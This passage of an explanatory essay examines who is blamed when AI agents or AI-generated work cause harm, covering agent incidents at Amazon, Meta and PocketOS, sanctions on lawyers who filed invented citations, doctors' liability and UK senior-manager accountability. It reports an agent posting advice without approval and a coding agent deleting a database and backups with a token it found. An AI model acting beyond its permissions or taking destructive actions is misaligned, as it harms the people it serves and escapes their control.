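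Dismissal deserves the most attention because the employer decides it and may have caused the failure by giving one person too many requests to review. No good figures seem to exist on how often companies dismiss people for approving an agent's mistakes. A British employee can claim unfair dismissal, but only after losing the job.

Managers also disagree about whom to hold responsible. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports that Wharton School researchers surveyed more than 1,000 business leaders. About a quarter would blame the employee using the AI, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. About 10% chose the AI vendor, and roughly as many were unsure. The question was hypothetical, and the employee using an AI system is not always the person who approves its actions. Still, the answers suggest that reviewers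 can't predict whom their company would blame unless it has put this in writing.

### Incidents put down to user error

In several incidents involving AI agents in 2025 and 2026, companies blamed an employee for the harm. The best documented are at Amazon. After the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour outage in December 2025, Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was "user error", namely misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and "puts developers in control".

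Amazon has a point about the permissions, which would also have let a careless engineer delete the system. But "user error" leaves out some context reported in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use of the tool and tracked who adopted it. A senior employee called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon also responded by requiring peer review before anyone gets access to live systems. It would have had less reason to change the rules for everyone if one engineer's mistake had been the whole explanation.

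Amazon's retail website had four serious failures in one week in March 2026, one of which locked shoppers out of the checkout for about six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a *Financial Times* report that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents until somebody deleted the reference before a meeting about the failures. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called this a user error but accepted that its own systems had let the error spread too far.

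According to Fortune (2026), Amazon reportedly also planned to require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirement. If it did introduce one, senior engineers would be closest to the next failure, and without extra time for reviews they could become crumple zones themselves, blamed for failures they had little chance to prevent.

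At Meta, the person blamed had not used the agent. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers had access to sensitive data they had no permission to see. A Meta spokesperson said that the incident would have been avoided if the engineer who acted on the answer had "known better, or did other checks". It would also have been avoided if the agent had been unable to post without approval.

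By contrast, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, blamed the AI infrastructure when a coding agent deleted his company's database and backups. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports that the agent did this in nine seconds, using an access token it found elsewhere in the system. The infrastructure had no confirmation step and no limits on what the token could do. Crane had bought it from other companies, whereas Amazon sells Kiro and Meta built its agent in-house. A company risks losing customers if it blames its own product, but not if it blames a supplier. A few publicised incidents cannot establish a pattern, though, and the press reports don't say whether Amazon or Meta disciplined anyone.

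### How people divide blame

Experiments suggest that people blame a machine less when a person has also made a mistake. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about invented crashes in which a car with two drivers, each either a person or a machine, killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether it was the person or the machine. When a person and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less.

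Whenever a harmful step gets through an approval checkpoint, both the agent that proposed it and the person who approved it have made a mistake. If the result holds outside driving, adding a reviewer could reduce the blame on the agent even if the reviewer never stops anything. But the participants were judging short stories about strangers, and a court or an internal investigation would look at far more evidence.

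The way a company describes its AI can also change whom reviewers hold responsible. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked 1,261 managers in finance and human resources to review and sign off five documents that contained errors. The researchers attributed the documents to an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee. The label made no reliable difference across the whole sample, but it did matter among the 23% of managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts.

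| Managers with AI agents on the chart | "AI employee" compared with "AI tool" |
|---|---|
| Share of accountability given to themselves | About 9 percentage points lower |
| Share given to the AI system | About 8 points higher |
| Share of errors caught | 7 points lower |
| Requests for someone else to review | 22 points higher |

The managers felt less responsible, but they were still signing off, so they were just as exposed to blame. Wiles and colleagues call this an accountability wedge, because nobody can discipline an AI system. Their example of an AI employee is similar to the payments agent. It has a job title and monthly performance reviews, and it prepares invoices for payment, but a human manager must sign off each payment.

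The result needs confirmation. The paper is a preliminary draft, and 23% of 1,261 is about 290 people, or fewer than 100 for each label. Firms that put AI on their charts also differ from other firms in size and industry. But the payments company loses nothing by calling its agent a tool and telling reviewers in writing which decisions are theirs.

### Feeling responsible without a choice

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied human overseers by showing 274 participants videos from a simulated delivery drone in ten critical situations. In each one, participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all of them. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI had greyed out some of them as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one to choose from. In the first nine situations, the AI never greyed out the correct action. In the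 last, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

Participants with one selectable action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they knew less about the situation and did less to cause the outcome. Participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. The one-option group decided faster and better than the others because the only action the AI let them select was the right one.

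Faas and colleagues say in their abstract that judgements of the AI's responsibility did not change between groups, but their results include a significant difference between the group with one option and the group with six. They did not ask about the organisation that deployed the drone, so the study can't show whether participants would have blamed that organisation.

A payments reviewer also sees one proposal and can approve or reject it. The drone participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting could not save the drone. Rejecting a payment does stop the money, so the reviewer has a real choice unless managers routinely reverse rejections. In that case, the reviewer is closer to the participant with a single button and may feel just as detached from the result. The study did not test whether people who feel less responsible also check less carefully.

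### The case for holding reviewers accountable

Some reviewers are careless, and a reviewer who is never held accountable has less reason to pay attention. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested whether accountability helps, using students in a simulated cockpit. They told some students beforehand that they would have to account for their performance. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions. Those who were accountable only for speed or for staying on course did not show the same improvement.

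In an earlier, less encouraging study by the same group, telling professional pilots that they would be accountable made no difference. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they worked with the automation made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people.

According to a 1999 review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, people think more carefully when they know before deciding that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience also has to be well informed and care about how they reached the decision. Blame after a loss has few of these features, because it comes too late to affect the decision and the people assigning it already know the outcome.

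Blaming whoever approved a harmful payment would also punish many careful people. Suppose half of a company's reviewers are careful and catch 75% of harmful requests, while the other half are careless and catch 13.6%. If they all see the same number of requests, careful reviewers approve 0.25/(0.25 + 0.864), or about 22%, of the harmful requests that get through. If four in five reviewers are careful, their share rises to about 54%. A manager who dismissed the approver after each loss would then dismiss careful reviewers more often than careless ones.

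The payments company could use its random audits to get the benefit that Skitka and colleagues found, without waiting for a loss. Someone other than the reviewer's manager could ask each reviewer to explain a few of the sampled decisions every week. The questions should cover the checks the reviewer made, since holding the students accountable for speed did not help them.

### Protecting the frontline reviewer

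In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Donna Wilczek, an executive at the invoicing software company Basware, suggests starting from the principle that accountability "follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". An employee reviewing a request would then answer only for the decision they were actually able to make. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) describe an older version of this arrangement in the civil service, where officials accept limits on their discretion and carry little or no blame for the results as long as they follow the rules. Schmitz and Bryson argue that responsibility disappears into an AI system because of choices in how the technology or the institution was designed, so an organisation can choose to prevent it.

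An employer can indemnify a reviewer by promising to pay any damages and legal costs the reviewer incurs through work done in good faith. This promise is useful in Britain because employers can in theory recover damages from a careless employee. The House of Lords confirmed this in 1957 in *Lister v Romford Ice*, where a lorry driver had injured his own father at work. Insurers then agreed not to bring such claims in ordinary cases, but their agreement is not law. California requires employers to cover losses that employees necessarily incur in doing their jobs.

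The promise to indemnify a reviewer should include a separate lawyer for the reviewer, because the company's lawyers may want to argue that the reviewer was at fault. Vasquez waited more than five years between the crash and her sentence, and paying someone's damages does little for them during such a wait. Indemnity also can't spare a reviewer a criminal sentence or restore their reputation.

**No-blame reporting.** Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and other aviation staff report mistakes. If somebody files a report within ten days, the aviation regulator generally does not fine them or suspend their licence for an unintentional violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. European aviation law has a similar principle called just culture. Frontline staff are not punished for errors in line with their training and experience, but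 they are for gross negligence and deliberate violations.

At the payments company, a reviewer who realises an hour later that they approved a payment too quickly could report it without penalty, and the bank might still be able to stop the transfer. A reviewer who expected to lose their job would have a reason to stay silent. This protection has to apply even when the money has already gone, although the American aviation system would withdraw it in that case.

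**Immunity while the machine is in control.** The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains the clearest legal protection of this kind. When an authorised self-driving feature is driving, the person in the driving seat (the "user-in-charge") generally does not commit an offence because of how the car drives. The company behind the feature answers to the regulator instead. If the car demands that the person take over, the immunity ends when the time allowed for doing so runs out. People who are injured can claim from the car's insurer under an earlier law. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

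The Act would not have protected Vasquez, because it covers only vehicles that the government has authorised to drive themselves, and hers was a prototype that needed constant supervision. It does not cover software agents either, but its structure suits an approval checkpoint because it ties a person's responsibility to a clear handover with enough time to act. The payments company could write the same terms into its own policy, so that reviewers would not be responsible for steps that the rules or the machine screening let through. They would be responsible for a request only if their screen showed the facts that mattered and they had time to make the required checks.

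Somebody with no stake in the checkpoint's design should investigate losses, and the company should not announce a cause until they have finished. The operators at Three Mile Island were blamed within two weeks, while the Therac-25 technicians benefited from months of inquiry before the story became public. Investigators can also apply aviation's test of whether another person with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same conditions. Most people who had to clear 2,000 requests a day, at 14.4 seconds each, would have approved the £48,000 transfer. A reviewer with 100 requests, five minutes for each and a screen that showed "Calls to supplier: none recorded" would find it much harder to explain an approval after four seconds.

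## Professionals who sign AI-generated work

The clerk who approved the £48,000 transfer answers to an employer and has no licence to lose. A lawyer, doctor or engineer who signs work from an AI system takes a larger personal risk. Lawyers owe duties to the court and their clients, doctors owe duties to their patients, and engineers must protect the public. A regulator can stop any of them from practising, whoever employs them. They or their firms are usually insured, which gives an injured client a reason to sue. The insurance may cover the client's damages, but it often excludes fines and can't restore a licence.

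The law also makes some of these duties hard to pass on. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law supports their arguments. The Supreme Court described this duty in 1989 as a "personal, nondelegable responsibility". The lawyer's signature is a personal statement that the contents are sound, unlike the clerk's click, which commits the company to a payment.

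### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Language models sometimes invent court decisions with believable names and references. The best-known early sanctions for citing such cases came in Roberto Mata's injury claim against the airline Avianca. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to find supporting cases. Schwartz could not appear in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the document. Castel (2023), in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, found that LoDuca had read it for "flow" and grammar but had looked up none of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years.

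Legal Dive quotes Judge Castel's reasoning that an inadequate inquiry may be merely unreasonable, but that signing after no inquiry was bad faith. LoDuca had also lied to the court about being on holiday, to get Schwartz more time. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem when the airline first questioned the cases. He ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a single $5,000 penalty between them, though some later accounts give it as $5,000 each.

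In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, three experienced lawyers defending a former prisons chief each left it to somebody else to check the citations. William Cranford drafted two motions and sent them to his supervisors. One supervisor, Matthew Reeves, added citations from ChatGPT without looking them up, against the firm's policy. Cranford checked the additions only for typing errors, then signed and filed both motions. William Lunsford, who led the group, did not read the first motion. He scanned the second without looking up any cases and replied within about 15 minutes that he had no changes, since Reeves had already reviewed it. Five citations across the two motions were false.

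Judge Anna Manasco thought that modest fines had not deterred lawyers. She publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and reported them to their licensing bodies. They also had to give her order to the clients, opposing lawyers and judges in their other pending cases. The firm pointed out that real cases supported the same arguments, but she called that pure luck and gave no credit for it. She released two colleagues who were named on the motions but had played no part in them.

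England's High Court had considered two similar cases a few weeks earlier. In *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025), a trainee barrister cited five non-existent cases in a homelessness claim. She denied using AI tools for her research, and the court found no coherent explanation for the citations. The solicitor who instructed her did not normally check barristers' citations. When the council's lawyer wrote that the cases did not exist, the solicitor approved a reply, drafted by the barrister, that called the errors cosmetic. The court referred the barrister and the solicitor to their regulators. It cleared the paralegal, who had passed on every query and followed her supervisor's instructions.

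In the second case, a solicitor relied on legal research his client did with AI tools. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. Sharp said the duty to check applies whether lawyers rely on their own AI research or someone else's. She also warned managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers that courts would ask what they had done to make their lawyers comply.

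The Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) dealt with supervision more directly. The Law Society Gazette reports that a solicitor signed a claim form after a part-time trainee had drafted the legal grounds without verifying the references. Gatehouse Chambers' *AI hallucinations and professional liability* summarises the tribunal's conclusion that a lawyer who delegates work remains responsible for its accuracy. A supervisor who does not warn juniors about the dangers of AI research is likely to face a referral.

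### Substitutes for reading the cases

Some lawyers have used AI to check AI-generated work. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York lawyer who ran a brief through three rounds of AI review but never personally checked the citations. Fourteen of the 60 cases it cited did not exist. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a clerk in Louisiana found invented quotations in a lawyer's draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it.

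Others have relied on colleagues to check their work. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois case in which a partner who used ChatGPT knew that other partners would review her text. The lead lawyer said he did not consider case review part of his final review. Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) describes a senior partner in Delaware who blamed an oversight in a paralegal's check. His corrected brief removed the quotation marks around invented quotations but still misdescribed the cases.

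Falsely claiming to have checked AI-generated work can make matters worse. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) describes a New York case in which a lawyer told the court that she had manually compared citations with legal databases. The judge found this obviously false, because looking up any of the invented cases would have shown that it did not exist, and fined her $2,500.

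Filing a document through a lawyer's login can also count as the lawyer signing it. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026) describes a lawyer who let other people use his court filing account to submit papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. The court penalised him and his client jointly and referred him for discipline. A lawyer who gives an AI agent the same access would take a similar risk.

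| Ruling | Sanction on lawyers | Firm, others or client |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata*, New York, June 2023 | $5,000, shared | Firm shared the penalty |
| *Ayinde*, London, 2025 | Barrister paid £2,000; barrister and solicitor referred to regulators | Law centre paid £2,000; paralegal cleared |
| *Johnson v. Dunn*, Alabama, July 2025 | Three reprimanded, removed from the case and referred | Firm released |
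| Illinois, December 2025 | $10,000 on the partner who used ChatGPT | Firm paid $50,000 |
| *Flycatcher*, New York, 2026 | $38,877.59 in fees and costs | Client lost by default judgment |
| *Leiske v. Kidd*, Delaware, November 2026 | Senior partner sanctioned personally | Firm spared |

The firms fared differently partly because the courts used different powers. Rule 11 normally makes a firm share responsibility for its lawyers' breaches, but it excludes the kind of motion filed in *Johnson v. Dunn*. Judge Manasco therefore relied on the court's general power to punish misconduct, which requires something close to bad faith. She found no bad faith by the firm, Butler Snow, because it had warned its lawyers about AI in 2023 and required written permission to use it for research.

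In *Leiske*, a clear AI policy helped the firm even though a version of Rule 11 applied. *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned* (Krebs, 2026) reports a $2,500 fine in what appears to be the same ruling. But the Illinois firm paid $50,000 even though it also had a policy, which told lawyers to review AI output meticulously. An earlier version of that policy had required approval from the firm's leaders before anyone used AI in a brief.

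Managers and firms can face consequences too. Realtid's *AI-hallucineringar skakar juridiken* reports that a federal judge in San Francisco fined a managing partner $1,001 after a subordinate filed a brief with a false citation. The partner admitted that he had not reviewed the brief, although his name was on it. Solicitor News' *Judge refers solicitors to SRA over AI-generated fake case citations* describes an English court that referred a firm and two of its solicitors to the regulator.

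### Doctors who follow or reject the machine

A lawyer can look up a case in minutes, but a doctor often has no comparable way to check an AI system's estimate that a shadow on a scan is cancer. In 2024 Tom Lawton, an intensive care doctor, and colleagues argued that doctors risk becoming "liability sinks". In the usual arrangement, they said, the doctor only briefly checks the AI's recommendation but is legally answerable for a decision they may neither fully understand nor control. Lawton and colleagues prefer designs that leave more of the decision to the doctor and patient together.

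Their term can mislead about who pays. In England, an NHS hospital normally pays the damages when a doctor it employs is negligent. The doctor is more likely to face a regulator's investigation, a damaged reputation and the distress of having harmed a patient. American doctors are more often sued personally, though their insurers usually pay.

Whether a doctor was negligent depends largely on what other doctors would have done. English law accepts a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion supports, provided it has a logical basis. American courts have traditionally also looked to accepted practice. In 2019 the law scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen considered how this standard would apply to AI advice. A doctor who gives standard care is generally safe from liability, even if the AI correctly recommended something else. A doctor who follows the AI away from standard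 care may be liable if the patient is harmed. The safest course legally is to use AI only to confirm what the doctor would have done anyway, which wastes much of its value.

This could change if using AI becomes standard care, because ignoring it could then be negligent. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, already advised in 2024 that doctors who follow an AI recommendation should be able to justify it with evidence, and that those who depart from one should document why.

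### What mock jurors decided

Courts have decided few claims about doctors' use of AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. In an experiment published in 2021 by the law scholars Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, 2,000 American adults each read one of four stories in which an AI system advised a doctor on treatment and the doctor's decision harmed the patient. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice.

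When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. But when it recommended non-standard care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care did not get similar protection.

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues reported a larger effect in 2025. They had 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or lung cancer. Versions of the story differed in what an AI system had found, and participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

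| What the AI had found | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and participants learned how often it raised false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. The share of participants siding with the patient rose by 13 to 17 percentage points when an AI system had found the problem. It fell by only two to six points when the AI had also missed it, a difference that could be due to chance. Overruling the AI therefore increases a radiologist's risk more than agreeing with it reduces that risk.

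Radiologists who use AI face a double bind, because they can be sued whether they override it or accept its output. Suppose an AI system flags 100 scans and only ten show real disease. A radiologist who dismisses the 90 false alarms has created 90 records of disagreement with the AI, and one wrong dismissal could become the main evidence in a lawsuit. Ordering further tests for all 100 patients would avoid that risk, but 90 of them wouldn't need the tests. If the radiologist accepts whatever the AI reports, a patient with a disease it missed can still sue, and most of Bernstein's participants would have sided with that patient in the cancer case.

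Telling participants about false alarms removed the effect in the brain bleed case but made little difference for cancer. A hospital should still record how often its system is wrong, because its doctors may need that figure to explain why they reasonably disagreed with it. Real jurors would also hear expert witnesses, see the scans and deliberate, and many claims settle before reaching a jury. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which way doctors are pressured than of how often they would lose in court.

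### Auditors, consultants and engineers

In Britain, a senior partner signs a company's audit report in their own name on behalf of the firm. Under the Companies Act 2006, signing does not by itself add to that partner's civil liability, so the firm usually pays any damages. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, can still discipline the partner. In June 2025, it published guidance on documenting the use of AI. It also found that the six largest firms did not formally monitor how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

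Consultants generally have no licence to lose, so the main sanction is commercial. In 2025 Deloitte delivered a report to the Australian government, worth about A$440,000, on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to work that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte refunded the last instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a language model and listed 127 of the original 141 sources. The department said the recommendations had not changed. A client who had not checked the references would have had no reason to ask for a refund.

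American engineers who seal a design must have "responsible charge" of it, meaning real control over the work. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers applied this rule to a hypothetical case in 2024. An engineer used AI to write a report and checked it closely against professional journals, then used an AI drafting tool for plans and gave them only a high-level review. The plans omitted safety features that regulations required. The board accepted the use of AI for the report, apart from the engineer's disclosure of confidential information. It found that the engineer had not kept responsible charge of the plans.

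### When checking takes as long as the work

Suppose a lawyer needs a brief that cites 60 cases and would take 40 hours to write without AI. An AI system helps produce a draft in four hours. The lawyer then needs six hours to test the arguments and look for contrary cases the draft omits. Checking the citations adds another hour for each minute spent per citation.

| Approach | Hours | What the check would find |
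|---|---|---|
| Write by hand | 40 | Not applicable |
| AI draft, 15 minutes reading each case | 25 | Nearly all invented or misdescribed cases |
| AI draft, 2 minutes looking up each case | 12 | Invented cases, but few misdescribed ones |
| AI draft, 15 minutes on each of ten random cases | 12.5 | Depends on how many are false |

With full checking, the AI saves 15 hours. If the cases are long and each takes 30 minutes to check, the total rises back to 40 hours and the AI saves no time. The lawyer may then prefer to write the brief by hand, which also builds the knowledge needed to argue it in court.

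Looking up each case is quick and would have caught all 14 invented cases in the *Flycatcher* brief. It would not have been enough in Illinois, where opposing lawyers found 14 places in which cases did not support the claims they were cited for.

Sampling is good at exposing a careless process. If 14 of 60 cases are false, a random ten will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But if only one is false, the chance falls to about 17%, and the lawyer would have to check 57 cases to be 95% sure of finding it. Judge Manasco said a spot check would have exposed the problem in Alabama, but she was describing how little effort Cranford needed to find it, and did not suggest that a spot check would have satisfied his duty.

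How much a signer must check depends on what the signature certifies. A lawyer vouches for every case cited, so checking only a sample leaves part of that statement unsupported. An auditor gives "reasonable assurance" that the accounts as a whole are free from serious error, which allows sampling. Similarly, under the American Bar Association's 2024 guidance, a lawyer who has tested an AI tool on a smaller set of documents and found its summaries accurate may not need to read every contract in a large batch. Sampling would not be enough for an accountant asked to certify that none of the payments company's 2,000 daily steps was harmful, because a random sample of 100 would miss all four harmful steps on about 81% of days.

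Some signers can narrow what they certify. An engineer might seal only the calculations they have reworked, and Stephan could honestly have signed a narrower affidavit for GMAC. A lawyer filing a brief has less room to do this because court rules define what the signature certifies.

A signer who has no time to check and can't narrow the statement should refuse to sign or ask for more time. Suppose a firm budgets ten hours for the brief because the AI wrote the draft in four. The lawyer spends the other six on the arguments and has no time to look up any of the 60 cases. Keckley (2026) reports in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* that a Delaware lawyer received a brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that he had broken professional rules but fined only the other two lawyers. Asking for an extension would have been safer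 than relying on a judge's leniency.

Checking citations after a mistake takes much more work than checking them beforehand. Butler Snow paid another firm to review its lawyers' past filings, and 28 lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations. At 15 minutes per citation, that is about 600 hours. Looking up the five false citations beforehand would have taken about ten minutes.

### Does personal liability keep standards up?

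The case for personal liability is strongest for lawyers, because the signer can easily prevent the error and no one else has to sign. Personal liability also gives a junior lawyer a reason to question a partner's work. Cranford did not normally check citations that his supervisors added, and Lunsford did not expect him to. After the judge demanded an explanation, Butler Snow said it would require every citation to be checked before filing and needed to make clear that juniors must verify what seniors send them. Haringey Law Centre, which had instructed the trainee barrister in *Ayinde*, told its staff to check every barrister's citations. In both organisations, the threat of sanctions changed procedures as well as individuals' habits.

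The evidence that sanctions deter other lawyers is weaker. Another court had already sanctioned the partner in Illinois for at least 12 invalid citations. The Straits Times reports that the French lawyer Damien Charlotin has collected 1,600 examples of AI errors in court documents from 35 countries. The total doesn't show that sanctions fail, because lawyers now use AI far more and nobody knows how many checked their work for fear of punishment. Few lawyers have lost their licences. *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations* (Dino, 2026) describes one who did, but he was already facing disciplinary proceedings over a criminal conviction.

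Critics are right that personal liability can also protect the people who created the risk. None of the sanctions described here fell on an AI company. The managing partner in San Francisco had read the vendor's disclaimer, which warned of errors and left the checking to him. Employers also benefit when a court accepts a written policy as enough to show reasonable care. Butler Snow's policy required full checks, yet one of its practice groups routinely filed work without them. To judge whether the firm had taken care, a court could ask how many hours the firm allowed for checking and whether anyone had tested that the checks happened.

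The argument for moving liability away from the signer is much stronger for doctors. A radiologist can't look up the answer as a lawyer looks up a case, and may be blamed for either accepting or rejecting the AI's result. The hospital chooses the system and sets the number of scans each doctor reads, while the vendor knows most about how the system fails. Their purchase contract could require the vendor to cover losses when the system errs in its approved use. The doctor would still be responsible for what they control, such as examining the scan before seeing the AI's result and recording why they disagreed with it.

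## Making a senior manager answerable instead

A radiologist can lose a licence over an AI system that hospital managers chose. British banks once had a similar gap between control and blame. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes a named executive personally answerable for an area of the business. It has applied to banks since March 2016 and to most other authorised financial firms since 2019.

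### How the British regime works

Two regulators run it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety of banks and insurers.

1. **Named people.** The firm identifies who holds each of its most senior roles, and the regulators normally approve them before they start. It must also allocate certain responsibilities that the rules prescribe, such as guarding against financial crime.
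2. **Statement of responsibilities.** The firm gives the regulators a document for each senior manager that describes what that person answers for. Larger firms add a map of how the responsibilities fit together, so that nothing falls between two people.
3. **Reasonable steps.** Senior managers must take reasonable steps to control their area and make sure it follows the rules. They may delegate work, but only to an appropriate person, and they must oversee how that person does it.
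4. **Enforcement.** The regulator can act if the firm broke a rule in the manager's area and the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

The "certification" part covers less senior staff who could do significant harm. Their employer must certify each year that they are fit for the job.

The regulator has to prove that a senior manager failed to take reasonable steps. Parliament's original version would have made managers prove that they had taken them, but the government dropped this before the regime began. The regulator can fine a manager with no upper limit, suspend them, publicly censure them or ban them from the industry. A separate crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, covers reckless decisions that cause a bank to fail, but nobody seems to have been convicted of it.

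If the £48,000 transfer had gone through a bank's agent, the regulator would have to show that the bank broke a rule, for example by running inadequate controls, before it could penalise the senior manager. The fraudulent payment would not be enough on its own. Firms that hold only a payment-services licence have been outside the regime, so it may not cover the payments company. The company could still copy the regime in its own policies and contracts.

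### TSB's chief information officer

The most useful case for a deployer involves an ordinary computer system. TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, rented its systems from its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, TSB decided to move to a new platform built by Sabadell's IT company, SABIS. Carlos Abarca, who had run SABIS's Spanish business, became TSB's chief information officer. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) records that his statement of responsibilities included designing and managing the migration. He was also responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS.

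TSB could not in practice go back to the Lloyds system after the move. SABIS depended on 85 other suppliers, four of which it considered critical. On 4 April 2018, about two weeks before the move, it asked those four to confirm that they were ready. Three had done so by the next day, when SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident, although a few tests were unfinished. All but one of the assurances came with outstanding tasks or tests.

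On 17 April, Abarca signed a statement for the board. Its paragraph on SABIS ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board received a 972-page memo recommending the move, but not SABIS's letter. TSB switched over that weekend, and online, telephone and branch banking failed. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took at least eight months to resolve.

The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps, for three main reasons.

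- The assurances were partly "forward looking statements of good intention", and he never checked whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' replies critically.
- He knew that some tests were unfinished when SABIS wrote, but did not ask for an updated letter once they were done.
- TSB had moved some services early, including cash machines and the mobile app, and all of them had problems. Abarca had co-written a report on those problems in October 2017, but did not have SABIS's abilities formally reassessed.

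Supplier contracts that complied with the rules were also not enough. The PRA added that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities".

The PRA set the fine at £116,600, which was 15% of Abarca's income of £777,357 in the previous tax year. It cut this to £81,620, about 10.5% of that income, because he settled early. TSB had already paid the two regulators £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England.

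Abarca was far from a typical moral crumple zone, because he knew the supplier from the inside, had the authority to demand evidence and had nearly two weeks to ask for it. In his favour, he was instrumental in postponing the move from November 2017, when it was plainly not ready, and the PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. The direct causes were faults in configuration, capacity and coding, which more thorough questions might not have exposed. Because he settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what was reasonable.

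### Australia and the United States

Australia's Financial Accountability Regime is the one most similar to Britain's. It has covered banks since March 2024, and insurers and pension trustees since March 2025. Companies register their "accountable persons", who must take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of financial law. When two people hold the same responsibility, both are accountable for it. Companies must also defer at least 40% of these executives' variable pay, generally for four years, and reduce it if they fail in their duties. An executive can therefore lose pay without a regulator having to win a case against them.

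The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to sign each quarterly and annual report. They certify that, as far as they know, the report contains no material false statements, and that they have evaluated the company's controls. Congress passed the act after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

| | UK | Australia | US (Sarbanes-Oxley) |
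|---|---|---|---|
| Who is named | Senior managers in finance | Accountable persons in finance | Chief executive and chief financial officer of listed companies |
| What they answer for | Their area of the business | Their area of the business | Financial reports and the controls behind them |
| Main test | Did they take reasonable steps? | Did they take reasonable steps? | For the crime, did they know the report was false? |
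| Main personal penalties | Fine or ban | Loss of deferred pay, or disqualification | Fine, and up to 20 years in prison |

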